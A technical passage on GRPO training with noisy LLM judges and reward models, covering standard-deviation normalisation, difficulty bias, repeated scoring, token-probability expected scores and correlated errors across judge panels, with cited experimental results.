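A change in the relative strength of the separate penalty for drifting from the starting model may also explain the result. Removing the division changed that strength, as a change of baseline can. If the reward model's scores typically had a standard deviation above one within a group, removing the division weakened the penalty relative to the reward and let the model drift further. Rerunning the experiment with a retuned penalty would separate this effect from that of the division itself.

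In a more extreme case, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite both search queries and documents so that they match better (*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*). The reward was the quality of the resulting ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. A query's reward depended on how the model rewrote every document, and there were too many combinations of rewrites to try them all. The program therefore averaged the results of randomly drawn combinations, which left a sampling variance of about 0.00001.

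When all rewrites in a group were equally good, this small variance was the only source of difference between their rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation scaled the variance up to 1, a 100,000-fold increase. The advantages in those groups were then random, and training failed. Liu and colleagues kept the subtraction of the group mean but removed the division, and they report that training improved substantially.

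Noise this small did much more damage than the judge's noise of 0.64 in the running example because division increased the contribution of groups with equally good responses by much more. In the running example, a flat prompt already supplies 39% of the squared advantages before division, and division can raise this only to 50%. In the search study, groups of equally good rewrites supplied almost nothing before division and as much as any other group afterwards. Division can therefore do more harm when the reward is less noisy, as long as a little noise remains to keep the scores in a group from being exactly equal.

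### Right-or-wrong rewards

Verifiers that mark answers 0 or 1 usually do produce exactly equal scores, and the standard deviation then has a simple form. If a share $\hat p$ of the group is right,

$$d=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)},\qquad A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. The standard deviation is largest when half the answers are right, so dividing by it gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. This effect is called the difficulty bias, and Li and colleagues credit the observation to the paper on Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO without the division.

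The size of the bias depends on the size of the group. Let $p$ be the model's true chance of a right answer. The score vectors of right answers average $\nabla p/p$ and those of wrong answers $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Putting these into the update gives the prompt's expected contribution:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\right]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

In a very large group, the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which has no upper limit. In a small group, the weight can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, because most groups for a nearly solved prompt contain only correct answers and contribute nothing. The table gives the weight relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time.

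| Chance of a right answer | Standard deviation | Very large groups | Groups of 64 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.10 | 5.03 | 3.39 | 1.41 |

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about single groups. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the rewards have a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

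This may be why division made almost no difference when Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with groups of eight. Averaged over four tests, the model's accuracy was 23.40% with division and 23.50% without. They attribute this to exact marks, which leave no noise for division to amplify. But division reweights prompts even when every mark is correct, so the small groups probably mattered too. These runs also had no penalty for drifting, so removing division could not change the penalty's relative strength, as it may have in the chat runs.

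When marks are exact, the difficulty bias changes the goal rather than adding error. The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so with very large groups GRPO raises the average of that function instead of the average chance of success. Raising a prompt from 1% to 2% counts for about four times as much as raising another from 50% to 51%. This may suit someone who wants progress on hard problems, but raising a prompt from 98% to 99% counts just as much as raising one from 1% to 2%.

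Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when the rewards are inexact. Suppose a model always solves a problem, but the verifier wrongly rejects one answer in twenty. In 34% of groups of eight answers, at least one correct answer gets a reward of 0. The reward differences in those groups come entirely from verifier mistakes, but the division gives the groups as much weight as ones where some answers are actually wrong.

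### Division as an adaptive step size

Ge and colleagues argue that GRPO benefits from this reweighting. They show that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the parameters move, is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. When the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, the curvature is small and a long step is safe. At a success rate of one half, the curvature can be large and a long step can overshoot. A single step size small enough for the most sharply curved prompt is too small for the rest. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ lengthens the steps on the flatter prompts.

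Their proof assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, that the model has a simple log-linear form, and that the gradients of different prompts don't interfere. Under these conditions, the guaranteed rate of convergence improves by a factor

$$C=\tfrac52\times\text{average within-prompt standard deviation}$$

where the average runs over prompts and training steps. Division improves the guarantee if $C$ is below 1, which requires an average standard deviation below 0.4. (The largest possible value is 0.5.) In training runs on school mathematics, $C$ ended at 0.28 for easy problems and 0.45 for hard ones. However, it was already below 1 in the first 100 steps, when training with and without division gave the same accuracy. Gradients of different prompts also began to interfere as training went on.

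The proof assumes exact gradients and exact standard deviations, so it doesn't account for noise. With exact rewards, a prompt's gradient shrinks so fast as the model learns to solve it that it still vanishes after division. With a reward model, division scales the remaining errors up to full size. A noisy judge also removes most of the benefit of division. In the running example, a prompt's standard deviation can fall only from 1.0 to 0.8 as its responses become equally good, so division would lengthen its steps by at most 25%.

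In experiments with exact rewards, Ge and colleagues compared three divisors, subtracting the group mean first and using three random seeds for each. The first three columns show results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the last shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it was trained on.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 | 7B model, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
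| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

For the smaller model, GRPO's division scored 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than no division, a gap of about 2.5 to 5 standard errors. The learning rate didn't favour GRPO, since every method used the rate that worked best without division. The gap opened between steps 100 and 300, when some prompts had become much easier for the model than others.

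For the larger model, the three divisors gave indistinguishable results. The model could already solve 68% of the questions before training, so most groups had uniform rewards and the rest had similar success rates, leaving little for division to adjust. In a single run on harder questions, division scored about 6 points higher on a held-out competition test, but the test was small and the checkpoint scores were noisy.

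Avoiding uniform groups helped the larger model more than any choice of divisor. Ge and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that keeps a running estimate of each prompt's standard deviation and samples prompts in proportion to it, so it rarely samples solved prompts. This version reached 87.1%, about one percentage point above the others. It also largely removes the difficulty bias, because a prompt with half the standard deviation gets twice the weight but is sampled half as often.

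In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation varied widely between tasks. GRPO, which divides, and Dr. GRPO, which does not, tied at 12.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and at 91.2% on mathematics questions. They were within a point of each other on a numbers game. But on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. The reward there is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so if one attempt in sixteen succeeds, division multiplies the group's advantages by 4.1. That may well have mattered because training also included a separate term that encourages varied output and does not change with the rewards. If so, multiplying all rewards by a constant might have worked too.

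### Other ways to set the scale

Someone training with a learned reward model or a judge has good reason to avoid GRPO's divisor. The simplest alternative is to subtract the group mean without dividing. This needs no extra computation, but the size of the advantages then depends on the scoring scale. Switching the judge from marks out of 10 to marks out of 1 would make a separate drift penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward. The penalty also becomes relatively stronger during training as the responses to each prompt become more alike.

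Dividing all advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch keeps their size steady without favouring any prompt. REINFORCE++ does this, but it subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean. When Liu and colleagues tried it in the search study, the difficulty of the query dominated the advantages. All rewrites of an easy query got positive advantages, and all rewrites of a hard one got negative ones. The subtraction causes this problem, not the division, although they attribute it to batch-wide normalisation as a whole. In the running example, differences between prompts make up 80% of the squared advantages after the batch mean is subtracted, and dividing everything by 2.24 doesn't change that share. Subtracting the group mean before the batch-wide division avoids the problem.

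One compromise is to set a floor on the divisor, so that the program divides by the group's standard deviation or by a constant, whichever is larger. GRPO code often adds a constant to the divisor, but it is usually tiny and only prevents division by zero. A sensible floor is the standard deviation of the scoring noise, here 0.8, because a group whose scores vary less than that shows no sign of real differences. If a reward model always gives the same response the same score, this floor would be zero. Its scores for reworded versions of the same response are then a better guide to where to set the floor, as they were for the judges of travel plans.

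For each of the earlier pairs of prompts, the table gives the share of the squared advantages that comes from the prompt from which the model can learn nothing. The baseline is the group mean, and each group's standard deviation is assumed to be measured exactly.

| Method | Flat prompt beside a typical one, noisy judge | Reward-model error of 0.05 beside a real spread of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation (GRPO) | 50% | 50% |
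| Group's standard deviation, at least 0.8 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 39% | 0.2% |
| No division | 39% | 0.2% |
| Dropping the group that varies less | 0% | 0% |

Dropping groups looks best in the table, but it depends on finding the right groups to drop. DAPO drops only groups whose rewards are all equal. This works for a verifier's marks, but it would have missed the groups that caused the failure in the search study, because their rewards differed by tiny amounts. *RAGEN-2* instead ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked prompts that together account for 90% of the total variance. With this filter, GRPO's success rate rose from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban but fell by 3 percentage points on FrozenLake.

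Filtering by variance works poorly with a noisy judge, because the observed variance includes the noise. In the running example, a flat prompt would show a higher variance than a typical prompt about 29% of the time, with eight responses to each. *RAGEN-2* found a similar limit on FrozenLake, where the filter helped when up to half of the agent's moves were random but lost its advantage when 80% or more were.

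Dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean gives a quick check of whether to filter. In *RAGEN-2*, this ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered performance by 5 points. The right threshold depends on the kind of reward. With groups of eight and normally distributed scores, chance alone produces a ratio of 0.53 even if all prompts have the same true variance. A judge's scores would therefore need a clearly higher ratio to justify dropping prompts.

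Filtering also changes the goal of training, since the update no longer represents the omitted prompts. It shortened training steps on Sokoban by 26% to 41%, because the program computed gradients for fewer responses. Filtering saves less with a paid judge, because the run generates and scores every response before the filter discards any. Ge and colleagues avoid that waste by choosing prompts from their past scores. With a noisy judge, though, the running estimate should track the stable spread rather than the total spread, or flat prompts will be chosen almost as often as the rest.

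## Scoring each response several times with one judge

None of the methods so far reduces scoring noise. A baseline removes differences between prompts, and rescaling changes how much each prompt counts, but each response's score still contains the noise of a single judge call. In the running example, this noise has a variance of 0.64, nearly two thirds of the variance that remains after subtracting a good baseline. The direct way to reduce it is to have the same judge score each response more than once and average the scores.

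### What averaging removes

Suppose the judge scores each response $J$ times and its noise is independent from call to call. Averaging then divides the noise variance by $J$. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of expected scores among responses to one prompt and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the scoring noise. With a leave-one-out baseline, the average squared advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i-b_i)^2]=\frac{G}{G-1}\left(\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{J}\right)$$

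The factor in front applies to both terms because the baseline is an average of the same kind of scores, so repeated scoring makes the baseline less noisy too. In the running example with eight responses, scoring each response four times instead of once lowers the average squared advantage from 1.14 to 0.59. Infinitely many scores would lower it to 0.41, of which 0.36 is the stable spread and 0.05 comes from estimating the baseline with only seven other responses.

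Averaging doesn't remove systematic reward error, so the expected update stays biased. Because averaging makes the rewards less noisy, the model learns both the real differences in quality and the judge's consistent mistakes in fewer steps.

Some judges score so consistently that there is little noise to remove. *Loupe* (2026), a paper on agents that generate videos, had a judge score each step of 1,000 trajectories three times. On 93.6% of the steps, the highest and lowest scores were within 0.1 of each other. Repeated scoring would help there only if the real differences between steps were just as small. By contrast, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training agents for peer review, found that win rates from repeated trials had a standard deviation of more than a fifth of their mean. That project left the judge out of the reward. Averaging could have reduced the variation, but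 the judge's preferences also depended on the order of the responses, and repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't correct that error.

### How many scores to buy

Each extra score uses money that could have bought another response. Let $c_r$ be the cost of generating a response and training on it, and $c_s$ the cost of one score. A budget $C$ pays for $C/(c_r+Jc_s)$ responses, so the variance of the update is proportional to

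$$\frac1C\left(\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{J}\right)(c_r+Jc_s)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that don't depend on $J$, a term $\sigma_s^2c_sJ$ that grows with it and a term $\sigma_\varepsilon^2c_r/J$ that shrinks. The total is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which happens at

$$J^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_s^2}\times\frac{c_r}{c_s}}$$

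If generating a response uses four times as much of the budget as scoring it once, $J^*$ in the running example is about 2.7, and three scores per response give about 20% less variance than one score for the same total budget. If the two use equal amounts, $J^*$ is 1.3, and it is better to generate more responses than to score each one twice. Since the number of scores must be whole, going from $J$ to $J+1$ scores per response is worthwhile when $J(J+1) < (J^*)^2$.

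| Scores per response | Average squared advantage, G = 8 | Advantages with the wrong sign | Variance at equal cost, response costs 4 scores | Variance at equal cost, response costs 1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 24% | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 21% | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 19% | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 14% | 1.06 | 1.98 |
| Infinitely many | 0.41 | 0% | – | – |

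The last two columns assume that every score costs the full price, but repeats can cost less. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, requested several scores in one call, so they paid only once for the judge to read the prompt and the response. Eight scores then cost five times as much as one, so each repeat cost about 57% as much as the first score. At that price, two scores per response beat one by 13% even when a response costs no more than a single score. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* instead checked only half of the grading criteria during training, which cut the number of judge requests by 49%.

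The formula slightly overstates the benefit of repeated scoring, because it ignores the variance between prompts' gradients, which falls with extra responses to new prompts but not with extra scores. If the variance between prompts is 1/49 of the variance within prompts, as in the earlier example with groups of eight, $J^*$ falls from 2.7 to 2.3. Scoring each response twice is then best, and saves 14%.

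The benefit of extra responses also depends on whether training data or computing is limited. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt on mathematics with 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with groups of 32 learned the most from a given number of distinct training samples, but small groups were more effective when the computing budget was small.

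The best number of scores per response can rise during training. If the standard deviation of expected scores fell from 0.6 to 0.3 as the model's responses became more uniform, $J^*$ would double to 5.3. A run could therefore start with one or two scores per response and add more when a new measurement shows that the standard deviation has fallen.

All of this assumes that the program neither divides advantages by the group's standard deviation nor clips the update. With division, the squared advantages average 1 however often the judge scores, so reducing the noise strengthens the signal instead of shrinking the advantages. Four scores reduce a typical group's standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.72, which makes its average contribution to the update about 39% larger. But division cancels the benefit for a flat prompt, one whose responses are all equally good. When a flat prompt is paired with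 a typical one, four scores lower its share of the squared advantages from 39% to 24% without division. With division, its share is 50% regardless of the number of scores.

Averaging also removes the noise that kept the standard deviation of the scores large. With enough calls, dividing by it can scale a judge's small, stable errors up to full size, as it does a reward model's, so it makes sense to drop the division before paying for more scores. Clipping matters less, but it can waste some of the money, because a token whose probability has already moved past the limit adds nothing to the update, however accurate its advantage.

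### Gains in ranking accuracy

Lail and Markham tested repeated scoring on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. Each example has a query and four responses, one of which is known to be the best. The judge scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and it got an example right only if the best response had the highest mean score, with no tie. The judges were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, run at temperature 1 without extended reasoning.

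| Judge | 1 call per response | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size model | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| Mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| Nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 71.4% |

These figures are for repetition alone, with the benchmark's standard instructions. The gain from eight calls was 9.8 points for the full-size model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. At every size, three calls gave a little under 70% of that gain.

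Lail and Markham also added a sentence to the judge's instructions saying what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. For the full-size model, this raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 points with eight. Together the two changes raised accuracy by 11.9 points, of which repetition accounted for between 8.9 and 9.8, depending on which change is counted first. The added sentence helped the judge tell responses apart but hardly changed the noise, since the standard deviation of a response's scores averaged about 0.3 points with or without it.

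The study's headline gain of 13.5 points is for eight calls to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the added sentence, measured against a single call to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison also changes the judge. Sonnet gained 10.4 points from repetition.

Ties may account for much of the improvement. Eight calls reduced the full-size model's tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, and the benchmark counts every tie as a mistake. Choosing at random between two responses tied for the top score would be right up to half the time. Accuracy could then be as high as 82% for one call and 84% for eight, so the gain could be as small as two points. Training treats ties more like a random choice than a mistake, because two tied responses get equal advantages.

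Calling a cheap judge several times can still be good value. Eight calls to mini cost 1.2 times as much as one call to the full-size model and were 7.5 points more accurate. But more calls bring mini's average closer to its own expected score, which may differ from the larger model's. Five mini calls picked the same best response as eight full-size calls in 77.5% of examples, and eight mini calls did so in 78.7%. Lail and Markham can't tell whether the remaining disagreement is stable or leftover noise, but the small gain from three more calls suggests that much of it is stable.

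Setting the judge's temperature to zero, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) did in all 41 of its GRPO runs, was a poor substitute for repeated scoring in Lail and Markham's tests. One call was about as accurate at temperature 0 (72.5%) as at temperature 1 (71.7%), and far less accurate than eight calls at temperature 1 (81.5%). At temperature 0 the judge probably repeats much the same reasoning, errors included, so further calls can't average those errors out. The judge was still not fully repeatable at temperature 0, and eight calls raised its accuracy to 77.1%.

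### The missing training runs

Ranking responses more accurately on a benchmark does not necessarily produce a better trained model. The four responses in a RewardBench 2 example may differ more from one another than eight attempts by one model at the same prompt do. The benchmark also counts only whether the best response comes first, while a training update uses the advantages of all the responses. A direct test would train models with one, two and four judge calls per response and keep everything else the same. A limited search found no published run like this. Chen and colleagues score stored responses several times to measure a judge's noise, but they score each response only once during training.

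The nearest analogue is a study of recommender systems, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), in which several people had answered the same request with different recommendations. A reward based on one person's answer therefore depended on whose answer the program used. Averaging the reward over all of them raised recall, the share of relevant items that appeared in the model's top 20 suggestions, by 1.35 points in one comparison and 1.02 in another. This supports the idea that a less noisy reward trains a better model. But people's tastes differ for good reasons, and averaging over them also changes the training objective, while averaging repeated scores from one judge does not.

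### Reading the expected score from token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. If a judge's answer is just a number, these probabilities give the expected score from a single call:

$$\bar r=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of score $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid scores sum to 1. Suppose the judge gives a 6 with probability 0.5, a 7 with 0.4 and an 8 with 0.1. The expected score is 6.6, and a single sampled score would miss it with a variance of 0.44. Reading the probabilities removes all of that noise at the price of one call.

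Many judges, however, write an explanation before the score, and the score probabilities then depend on that explanation. The calculation removes the randomness in choosing the final number but not in the explanation. If the explanation caused 0.48 of the 0.64 in the running example, the noise would fall only to 0.48, a smaller reduction than a second full call would give. Zhang and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts most consistently when they wrote no explanation, which suggests that explanations are a real source of noise. Asking for the score first avoids the problem but changes the judge, so its accuracy needs to be checked again.

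Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combined expected scores with a finer scale. Their judge scored responses out of 100, and they converted the result to a five-point scale. They then counted how often two responses' scores disagreed with the judge's direct comparison of the pair. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the rate fell from 23.3% with ordinary five-point scores to 17.1% with expected scores, and to 14.9% with the finer scale as well. Some of this improvement is automatic, because equal scores count as a disagreement whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, and expected scores are rarely exactly equal. (The paper's printed formula exponentiates the probabilities before rescaling them, which would pull every score towards the middle of the scale. It should use the logits, or simply divide each probability by their sum.)

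Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose better and worse responses to 5,000 questions. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, so the model learned from comparisons without sampling new responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for a Llama model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for a Qwen model. Both the scale and the calculation had changed, so the gain can't be credited to expected scores alone.

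A test within GRPO was less encouraging. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with expected scores from two judges, giving more weight to whichever judge was more certain. The model scored 0.330 on the HealthBench test, compared with about 0.339 when it was trained with ordinary scores from the better judge alone. The experiment changed the number of judges and the scale along with the scoring method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method either. Expected scores also require the judge's token probabilities, which Google's interface for Gemini did not supply. The study used a five-point scale so that every score was a single token and the top five probabilities could cover them all. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model may write 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, and the program must not mistake that first digit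 for a score of 1.

### Spending calls where the noise is largest

Scoring every response the same number of times can waste calls if the judge's scores are consistent for some responses and erratic for others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, always give the next call to the response with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, its noise variance divided by the number of calls it has already had. Each response's number of calls ends up proportional to its noise variance. In practice the variances are unknown, so their method first scores every response the same number of times and then uses deliberately high estimates of the variances.

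Saha and colleagues tested the adaptive method by having two small models rate 1,000 responses 30 times each on four qualities, then simulating further calls by drawing from the stored ratings. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error in any response's average was 0.41 with 50,000 calls divided equally, 0.29 with 100,000 divided equally, and 0.27 with 50,000 divided adaptively. They conclude that the method halves the number of calls needed. This held for four of the eight combinations of model and quality. In the other four, the adaptive method with half the calls was somewhat less accurate than equal division.

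The method is a poor fit for training for two reasons. The experiment used at least 50 calls per response, about 20 of them to estimate the variances, while the earlier calculation supports using one to five. The method also minimises the largest error in any response's average score, but an update depends on the average squared error across responses, which the method does not reduce. If the calls are proportional to the variance, every response's average has the same error variance, which equals the mean error variance under equal allocation.

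For a fixed total number of calls, the average squared error is lowest when each response gets calls in proportion to the standard deviation of its noise. Suppose half the responses have a noise variance of 0.37 and the other half 1.77, the values that Zheng and colleagues found for poor and middling travel plans. If the variances are known, this allocation reduces the average error variance by 12% compared with giving every response the same number of calls.

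Estimating the variances from the same scores can also introduce bias. For example, a response that scores 9 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise has an expected score of 8.5. If the program stops after two equal scores and makes two more calls when they differ, the final average has an expected value of 8.7, because a pair of nines is never averaged with further scores. The bias depends on the response, so it adds a systematic error to the reward that later averaging can't remove. Using an earlier measurement to fix the number of calls for each category of prompt avoids this bias and needs no warm-up.

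Lail and Markham's results also favour the simpler method. They used the variance of mini's scores to decide how many times to call the full-size model, averaging at most two calls. This reached 74.9% accuracy on held-out examples, at 1.6 times the cost of the single-call baseline. Eight calls to mini alone reached 79.2% on the full set, at 1.2 times the baseline cost. Variance was a weak guide to mistakes, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

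### Judging the whole group in one call

Part of a judge's noise may come from its strictness varying between calls. If the judge scores each response in a separate call, it may score some more strictly than others. Scoring all eight responses in a single call applies the same strictness to all of them, and the leave-one-out baseline then subtracts its effect.

Let $\rho$ be the share of the noise variance that the responses in one call have in common. The average squared advantage becomes

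$$\frac{G}{G-1}\left(\sigma_s^2+(1-\rho)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2\right)$$

so one group-wide call does the work of $1/(1-\rho)$ separate scores per response. If half the noise is common, the figure for the running example falls to 0.78, the same as with two scores each. At three quarters, it falls to 0.59, the same as with four. The judge reads the prompt and the grading instructions once instead of eight times, so the call may even cost less than one round of separate scores.

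The judge may compare the responses with one another, which would break the independence condition behind the leave-one-out baseline. A model could then raise its advantage by making the other answers look worse, perhaps by warning that most answers to this question overlook some point.

The judge may also favor whichever response comes first. If a program lists responses as they finish, the short ones come first, and this bias would train the model to write shorter responses. Shuffling the group before every call prevents this by turning the bias into noise.

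The judge may also grade less reliably when a single call covers a long group of responses. Chen and colleagues put several claims about the same document into one call to save money, and they test different batch sizes because large ones can make the grading ambiguous. The same kind of test works for groups of responses. The judge scores a stored set of groups several times with a separate call for each response, and several times with one call for each group and the responses shuffled. The program subtracts the group's mean score in each round, then compares the stable spread between responses with the noise across rounds. Lower noise alone would not be enough, since a judge that always gives all eight responses a 7 has no noise but provides no training signal.

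## Averaging different reward models and judges

Averaging repeated calls to one judge doesn't remove its consistent mistakes, but a different judge may not make the same ones. If one judge overrates confident answers and another doesn't, averaging their scores cuts that error in half, but if both overrate confident answers, the average will too.

### Shared and unshared error

Let $J$ now stand for the number of different judges, each scoring every response once. Suppose that their systematic errors $e_1,\dots,e_J$ all have variance $\sigma_e^2$ among the responses to a prompt, and that any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so

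$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma_e^2+J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma_e^2}{J^2}=\sigma_e^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

As $J$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches $\rho\,\sigma_e^2$. Dividing one judge's error variance by the variance of the average gives the effective number of judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people on the same street tend to give similar answers. Averaging five judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduces variance as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and adding more such judges can never raise that number above $1/\rho=2$.

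Scoring noise is independent across judges, so averaging $J$ judges divides its variance by $J$, as with repeated calls. In the running example, we earlier split the stable spread of 0.36 into 0.25 of real quality and 0.11 of systematic error. Here we also assume that the judges' systematic errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Scores for each response | Systematic error | Scoring noise | Total variance within a prompt | Correlation with quality |
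|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.110 | 0.640 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One judge, five calls | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Five judges, one call each | 0.066 | 0.128 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| One judge, unlimited calls | 0.110 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited judges | 0.055 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Averaging five different judges lowers the variance of the update by only 9% compared with averaging five calls to one judge. Different judges are worth using because they reduce the variance of the systematic error by 40%, which changes the direction of the update.

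The correlation has to be measured between judges' stable errors. In single scores, noise lowers the measured correlation from 0.5 to 0.07. The formula would then give 3.9 effective judges out of five, but most of that apparent diversity comes from noise.

### How similar real judges' mistakes are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority label of 100 people as correct. On 1,000 items at temperature zero, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. This made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

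The majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If judges with the same error rates had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

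Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 13% to 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset. A test on preferences between two responses gave a similar result, 2.0 effective judges. But the correlations compare errors across separate items, while a policy gradient with a prompt-level baseline depends on errors among responses to the same prompt. If all judges are too harsh on one prompt, the baseline removes that shared error. The effective number of judges for training could therefore be higher or lower than 2.18.

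The formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$ assumes equally accurate judges. When accuracy varies, the best judge can be more accurate than the panel. Suppose two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the worse judge's errors have a standard deviation 50% larger. The plain average then has 19% more error variance than the better judge alone, and even ideal weights would give only 4% less than that judge. This may explain the medical training run described earlier, where a combination of two judges did slightly worse than the better one. In Kohli's tests, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers.

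Agreement between judges does not measure how correlated their errors are, because good judges also agree when they are both right. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six models check whether cited sources were relevant to a claim and supported it. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a kappa of 0.64 if half the citations were good.

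Leung and colleagues also found that judges with similar overall accuracy made different kinds of mistakes, some accepting too many bad citations and others rejecting too many good ones. A panel depends on such differences, which an accuracy score alone doesn't show.

Measuring the correlation between judges' errors requires a standard of quality, and errors in the standard distort the estimate. If a stronger model's score is used as the true quality, each of its mistakes makes every judge look wrong in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ in the standard adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance of the judges' errors. If $\tau^2$ equals the variance of each judge's own error, $\sigma_e^2$, judges with independent errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5.

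Using two standards with independent errors solves this problem. Computing one set of errors against each standard removes the standards' noise from the covariance between the two sets. An exact verifier and a held-out judge plausibly have independent errors, but two related language models probably don't. In Afrin and Shihab's check, two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor standard for open-ended prompts.

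### Disagreement as a warning

Since judges often make different mistakes, it is tempting to treat a large spread among their scores as a sign of error and a small spread as a sign of accuracy. To see what the spread measures, split each judge's error into a shared part $h$ and an individual part $u_j$, independent of each other. If $D$ is the variance of the judges' scores for one response around their mean, then

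$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(h)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The second equation doesn't include the shared error because that error moves every score by the same amount. The judges' shared bias toward confident answers could grow tenfold without increasing their disagreement. Disagreement therefore mostly measures the error that averaging already reduces.

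Disagreement is even less informative when the judges are noisy. For five judges in the running example, the individual systematic errors contribute 0.044 to $D$ and scoring noise contributes 0.512, so unusually high disagreement on a response is most likely due to scoring noise. A judge that is unusually strict on one prompt also raises the disagreement, even though its strictness doesn't affect the update.

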